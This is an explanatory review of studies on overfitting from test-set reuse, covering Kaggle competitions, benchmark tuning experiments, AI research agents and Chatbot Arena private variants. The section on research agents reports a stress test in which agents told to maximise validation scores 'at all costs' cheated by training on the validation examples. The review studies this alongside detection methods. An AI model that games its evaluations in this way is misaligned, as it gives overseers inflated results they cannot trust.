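Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), made this comparison for 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 used accuracy as the metric, 40 used AUC (which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones), 17 used a score for ranked lists, and 29 used one of two versions of log loss (which penalises confident mistakes).

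The competitions showed little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, a line fitted through all submissions stayed close to the diagonal where public and private scores are equal. In most competitions, the average difference between the two scores was between −2 and +2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive.

Adaptation should be strongest among the top submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% by public score. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, which had 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about a point better than its private ones. In a speech recognition contest of similar size, the private scores were better.

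A more sensitive test did find traces of reuse. For each submission, it calculated how often a random split of the labels would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Large differences were more common than chance would predict in most of the competitions examined closely. They were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as adaptation to the test set would produce. But with almost 200,000 test examples, as in the Allstate contest, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the test doesn't account for the similarity between many submissions.

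Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps. Roelofs and colleagues traced the gaps in two of them to non-random splits. One competition used brain recordings from only seven people and split them by person, and the other divided a robot's sensor readings into short sequences. The remaining three had small test sets, with 300 to 500 examples in total. Among competitions with other metrics, the exceptions included some where participants knew which examples were public and some that released the test set in stages. One competition needed a second stage because a team had found the first test set and its labels on a public website.

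Roelofs and colleagues do not count the small test sets as evidence of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gaps narrowed among the best submissions. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since reuse should do the most damage on small test sets. Chance differences are also largest on these sets, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. In one of these contests, which had 209 public and 209 private examples, a model with 80% accuracy would typically show a difference of about 4 points between the two sets by luck alone. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

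Competition results may also understate overfitting in papers. A Kaggle team wins on private labels, so it has a reason to distrust its public score, while a researcher who tunes on a benchmark usually publishes the tuned score itself. Still, *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed work on MNIST (handwritten digits), SQuAD and the Netflix Prize (film ratings) as well as the benchmarks above, and reported little to no overfitting from reuse. It warns that most of this evidence concerns classification and that predicting numbers may be more vulnerable.

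### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that researchers keep testing models that make the same mistakes. If two models have error rates μ₁ and μ₂ and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

of the images. For 66 ImageNet models, this formula gives an average of 0.62. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues measured 0.85. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

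For two models at the average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. Picking the best of many such models inflates the score by about a third less than picking the best of many independent ones. Mania and colleagues calculate that, for a test set of 50,000 images, the usual bound guarantees with 95% confidence that 257,397 models chosen in advance will all score within 1 point of their true accuracy. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Also assuming that some images are easy for every model and that errors on the rest are independent raises it to about 100 million.

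These figures are for models chosen without feedback. When researchers use earlier test results to choose new models, similarity could at best reduce the error rate from √(k/n) to about √(√k/n), or from 0.32 to 0.06 for k = 1,000 models and n = 10,000 examples. This requires a small set of representative models that closely resembles everything a researcher might have tried. Mania and colleagues do not show that this holds in real research, but they did find high similarity in an automated search that used earlier results to choose new CIFAR-10 models. Twenty randomly chosen models from that search agreed on 97.5% of images.

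Test labels are also harder to exploit when there are more classes, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) showed in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The majority-vote attack works because random lists of labels get noticeably different scores. With 50,000 examples and two classes, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 112 across lists. With 1,000 classes the standard deviation is only 7, so each score provides much less information about the labels.

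For m classes, they proved that k adaptive queries can push a score above chance by at most about

√(k log n / (mn)),

as long as k is below roughly n/m. An attacker therefore needs about m times as many queries as with two classes to get the same inflation. For ImageNet, n/m is only 50, and after that a looser limit of k log n / n applies.

The proof assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, but real researchers start with a good model. Feldman and colleagues therefore also attacked ImageNet using a standard classifier with about 75% accuracy. Their best attack used only the classifier's top two guesses for each image, which made the problem almost binary, and gained about 3 points after 5,000 queries. If a deliberate attack gains only that much, honest tuning is unlikely to account for most of the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained.

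Having many classes can't fully explain why test sets have held up under reuse, since CIFAR-10 has only ten and two-class Kaggle contests such as Dogs vs. Cats held up as well. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) proposes an explanation based on how briefly a model can be described. Researchers may also have limited overfitting by counting only clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another.

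### Rankings and absolute scores

In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from these studies that model rankings carry over to new data, while absolute scores do not, even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. The main ImageNet-era models kept their order even when researchers retrained them from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size.

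Model rankings tend to carry over to a new test set when the models differ by a clear margin, but a lead of a few tenths of a point may not. PNASNet ranked first on the original ImageNet test set with 82.9%, and a related model, NASNet-Large, ranked fourth with 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and NASNet-Large ranked first.

Hardt doubts that rankings will be as stable for language models. ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect. One model may beat another only because it saw more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

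Benchmarks also compare language models on many tasks at once, and combining the results into one ranking has the same problems as combining votes in an election. Adding a weak model to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the models at the top. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

Models are starting to outperform the people who evaluate them. Researchers can use other models as judges, but these favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a small number of human labels. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

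## Measured effects in controlled tuning, AI research agents and leaderboards

Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle scores show the combined effect of many people's choices, mixed with other differences in the data. An experiment can isolate the effect of choosing a model by its test score by training one pool of models, picking the best by validation score and the best by test score, and comparing the two. Fregonara and colleagues did this with 36,000 models.

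### Thirty configurations, chosen two ways

They used CIFAR-10, a small artificial digit task called MNIST-1D, and three GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). On each benchmark they tested eight architectures, and for each architecture they repeated this procedure 30 times:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
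2. Train 30 models, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters and a random seed.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the test score of the validation-chosen model from that of the test-chosen model.

The result of step 4 is the test-tuning gain. They compared its average with the run-to-run noise, measured as the standard deviation of the validation-chosen model's test score over the 30 repeats. The ranges below cover the eight architectures, in percentage points:

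| Benchmark | Test examples | Average test-tuning gain | Run-to-run noise | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 26% |

In almost all the runs with no gain, both rules picked the same model. This helps explain why the average gains are smaller than the gains expected from 30 equally good, independent models, which would be about 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC. The measured average is about a quarter of the expected gain on CIFAR-10 and about half on MRPC.

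To check whether the gain was real, Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000-image replication of the CIFAR-10 test set. The validation-chosen models averaged 86.16% and the test-chosen ones 86.12%. So tuning on the test set had raised the reported score without making the models better or noticeably worse.

For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the run-to-run noise. This comparison understates the harm, because noise averages out over repeated runs, while the gain is always in the same direction. Most of this noise also comes from which examples land in the test set. For DeBERTa, the best model on MRPC, sampling 750 examples should by itself give a standard deviation of 1.26 points, and the measured figure was 1.33. When researchers compare two models on the same public test set, much of that noise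 is common to both and cancels, but any inflation of one model's score remains.

Rankings barely changed when the same rule applied to every model. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE, the order was identical under both rules. MRPC and CoLA each had one swap, between adjacent models that scored within 0.3 points of each other. These rankings use averages over 30 runs, so they are more stable than rankings based on one run per model.

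Unequal treatment is another matter. These are the top two models on MRPC:

| Model | Tuned on validation data | Tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.23% | 87.22% |
| RoBERTa | 85.96% | 87.13% |

DeBERTa leads in both columns. But if one paper tunes RoBERTa on the test set and another tunes DeBERTa properly, RoBERTa appears to lead by 0.9 points. Tuning only the weaker model of each neighbouring pair on the test set would reverse the order of five of the seven pairs on MRPC and one of the seven on CIFAR-10.

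Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test-set tuning openly. Their results support this, since a reader who knows how each score was tuned can avoid the RoBERTa mistake. They also want to "normalize" the practice, but the evidence for that is weaker. Random search proposes each configuration without looking at earlier scores, so the experiment involves no adaptive reuse. The search also tried only 30 configurations. One follow-up tried 100, and the two rules still agreed in 16 of 30 runs, but it also enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples, which makes overfitting less likely. Each measurement covers a single search, whereas a popular benchmark accumulates the choices of many groups, who also redesign their models and publish mainly their successes.

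### Small tabular datasets

Roth ran a broader, rougher experiment on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows, far fewer than CIFAR-10. The metric is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and picking the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Using the test set to decide when to stop training, which resembles choosing a checkpoint, added 0.008. Fitting a data-scaling step on the full dataset, which textbooks warn about more often, had almost no effect.

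The 0.040 is not a test-tuning gain in the sense used above, because Roth compared the test-chosen configuration with one picked at random and not with one picked on validation data. The pool mixed random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, so part of the 0.040 is the ordinary benefit of choosing a better algorithm. Dataset size helps to separate this benefit from luck, because luck shrinks as the data grows:

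| Rows | Best of ten configurations | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.126 | +0.152 |
| 1,000 | +0.050 | +0.059 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |
| 100,000 | +0.035 | +0.003 |

No seed is lastingly better than another, so Roth treats the gains in the seed column as pure luck and uses them to estimate how much of the gain in the configuration column is also luck. The estimate is about 90% at the median dataset size and 8% at 100,000 rows. The overall pattern is convincing, but the exact percentages are not. If luck shrinks as 1/√n, the seed gain should fall from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, but it fell to 0.007. The set of datasets also shrinks at that point, from 239 to about 150, which may explain some of the drop.

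Two other results suggest caution about the headline figures. With only one configuration, there is nothing to select and the difference should be zero, but Roth measured −0.021. It was negative on most datasets, so the two procedures must differ in something besides selection. In a separate experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. Even the lower figure is enough to reorder close competitors on a dataset of this size.

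### Research agents and short descriptions

An AI research agent is a language model system that writes training code, runs experiments and chooses what to try next. Agents are good subjects for testing adaptive reuse because they can query the same validation set hundreds of times, and every experiment depends on earlier scores. A fresh copy also has no memory of an earlier run, which is an advantage over human subjects.

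Three researchers at Amazon used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, with three agents that were all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. One agent, the explorer, improved a model step by step on validation scores. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent read its log and summarised the recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, trained a model using only that summary and the training data. Over eight datasets, including images, text and census records, the reproducers matched 38 of the explorer's 41 improvements. With an empty summary, they reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained the useful information.

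A short summary limits overfitting for the same reason that the Ladder's short score history does. There are few possible summaries, and each one leads to a model without any further look at the validation set, so the bound for models fixed in advance covers them all. For summaries of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the validation score of every such model is, with 95% confidence, within

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln 40) / 2n)

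of its true accuracy. Memorising validation labels takes far more room. Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 hold at most about 530 bits, while the labels of 5,000 two-class examples can take 5,000 bits.

This guarantee is weak. With those numbers, the formula allows an error of about 20 percentage points because it counts every string of tokens, including gibberish. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The test for a match was generous too. A reproducer passed if it came within 5% of the explorer's score in relative terms, so 89.3% accuracy counted as a match for 94%. The experiment can rule out large overfitting but would miss a gain of a point or two, the size Fregonara and colleagues measured. Better evidence on gains that small comes from a third portion of data that no agent saw, where the explorers' scores stayed close to their validation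 scores on all eight datasets.

The team then replaced the explorer's scores with one bit per model, indicating whether the model beat the best so far. This is similar to the Ladder, but without the rounded score. Explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on unseen data as those with full scores, or slightly better. The restriction also tightens the guarantee, because a run of up to 50 models with seven improvements has at most 14 million possible histories. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation images and an accuracy of 94%, the guarantee put the final score within 2.5 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. Across the five classification datasets, scores on validation and unseen data differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

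Agents can still overfit, as a stress test showed. The team gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On some datasets it also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38, and also failed to match 6 of the other 64. But the explorers had overfitted by training on the validation examples, which is contamination, not tuning. The result shows that failed reproduction exposes gross cheating, but it is still unknown whether it would expose the slow overfitting of an agent that sees only scores.

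### Overfitting or noisy evaluation

Earlier work on agents that enter Kaggle competitions had reported that results on the test set got worse as the search went on. The usual explanation was overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *AIRA2* with a new agent system built at Meta.

In the earlier systems, agents drew their own validation splits and reported their own scores. AIRA2 takes both jobs away from them. It splits the labelled data once and keeps the split for the whole run:

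- 80% is for training, and the agents see it in full;
- 10% is for scoring candidates during the search, and the agents see the scores but not the labels;
- 10% is for picking the final submission, and neither the agents nor the search procedure uses it before then.

The competition's test set stays separate from all of this. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 competitions and measured its percentile rank, roughly the share of leaderboard entries it beat. With one version of the underlying language model, the full system reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without the hidden split, it reached 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of computing did not improve its rank.

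Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested for overfitting directly. If the agents had overfitted the 10% used for the search, choosing the final submission on that portion should work clearly worse than choosing it on the untouched 10%. The choice made little difference, and test results kept improving either way. They conclude that evaluation noise had caused the earlier decline. A candidate could win because it was scored on an easy validation split, or because a bug in its scoring code reported a perfect result, and later candidates then built on it.

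This is good evidence against memorisation of the validation data. It doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes, because the comparison removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring together. The alternative to overfitting, noise, is also a problem, because choosing a candidate that got a lucky split is selection on luck, the same mechanism that inflates the best of many test scores. Even with the full protocol, choosing the final submission by its test score would have gained about 4 more percentile points. The researchers expect that real overfitting could still appear once agents have more computing power.

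A simpler safeguard is to show agents only validation scores and test once at the end. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this for 18 research tasks. An agent gets 100 steps, and then the framework selects the code with the best validation score and runs it on a hidden test set.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Language model developers can use leaderboard scores to choose between versions of a model even when the leaderboard has no fixed test set. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

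Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test several unreleased variants on the site and publish only their preferred variant's score. From January to March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

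The size of the gain from this practice is less clear. The paper's simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from ten variants according to the summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty according to the main text. Either way, the gain isn't all inflation, because the simulated variants differ in true quality and choosing the highest score also tends to select a better model. Similarly, some of Roth's 0.040 came from better algorithms.

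Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is due to chance and is well within the published margins of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21. That is enough to climb several places in a crowded part of the table, but a gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them.

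Differences in Arena scores may not carry over to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Developers also collect users' questions through each private variant, so those who test more variants get more of this data.

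Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release. They propose that the site publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time.

### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Leaderboard readers cannot correct for private variants because nobody outside the company knows how many there were or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many variants there could have been before a published lead would no longer hold up.

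The test assumes that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival model, and calculates how large a lead the best of k variants could then show by luck. A published lead survives k variants if luck would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. The required lead is smaller when the variants' scores are strongly correlated, because near-identical models offer few chances for a lucky score. For Meta's 27 variants, it is the same as for 5 to 19 independent models, depending on the correlation.

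The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, which suggests that private selection hardly matters. But leaderboards often rank models by an average over several benchmarks with equal weight, and then the smallest benchmark contributes most of the noise. Here a mathematics test with 1,319 questions accounted for 91% of the variance, against 9% for a general knowledge test with 14,042. The correlation of the averaged scores was only 0.46. (It rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects of the knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the random draw.)

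They then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed benchmarks. For 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tested only one model. Hidden selection could matter only for the other three pairs, all near the top. The third-ranked model's lead is no longer significant if its developer tried three variants. The first-ranked model's lead remains significant with 13 to 17 variants under the two lower correlations they assumed, but with only eight in a stricter calculation that allows for errors in the estimated inputs. The second-ranked model's lead remains significant with 27 variants, even under a correction that assumes nothing about correlation.

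The method's guarantee holds only if the developer fixed the list of variants before seeing any scores. Developers usually build new variants in response to earlier results. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard organizers ask developers for the number of variants and a record of when they fixed the list, or confirm the winner's score on fresh data.
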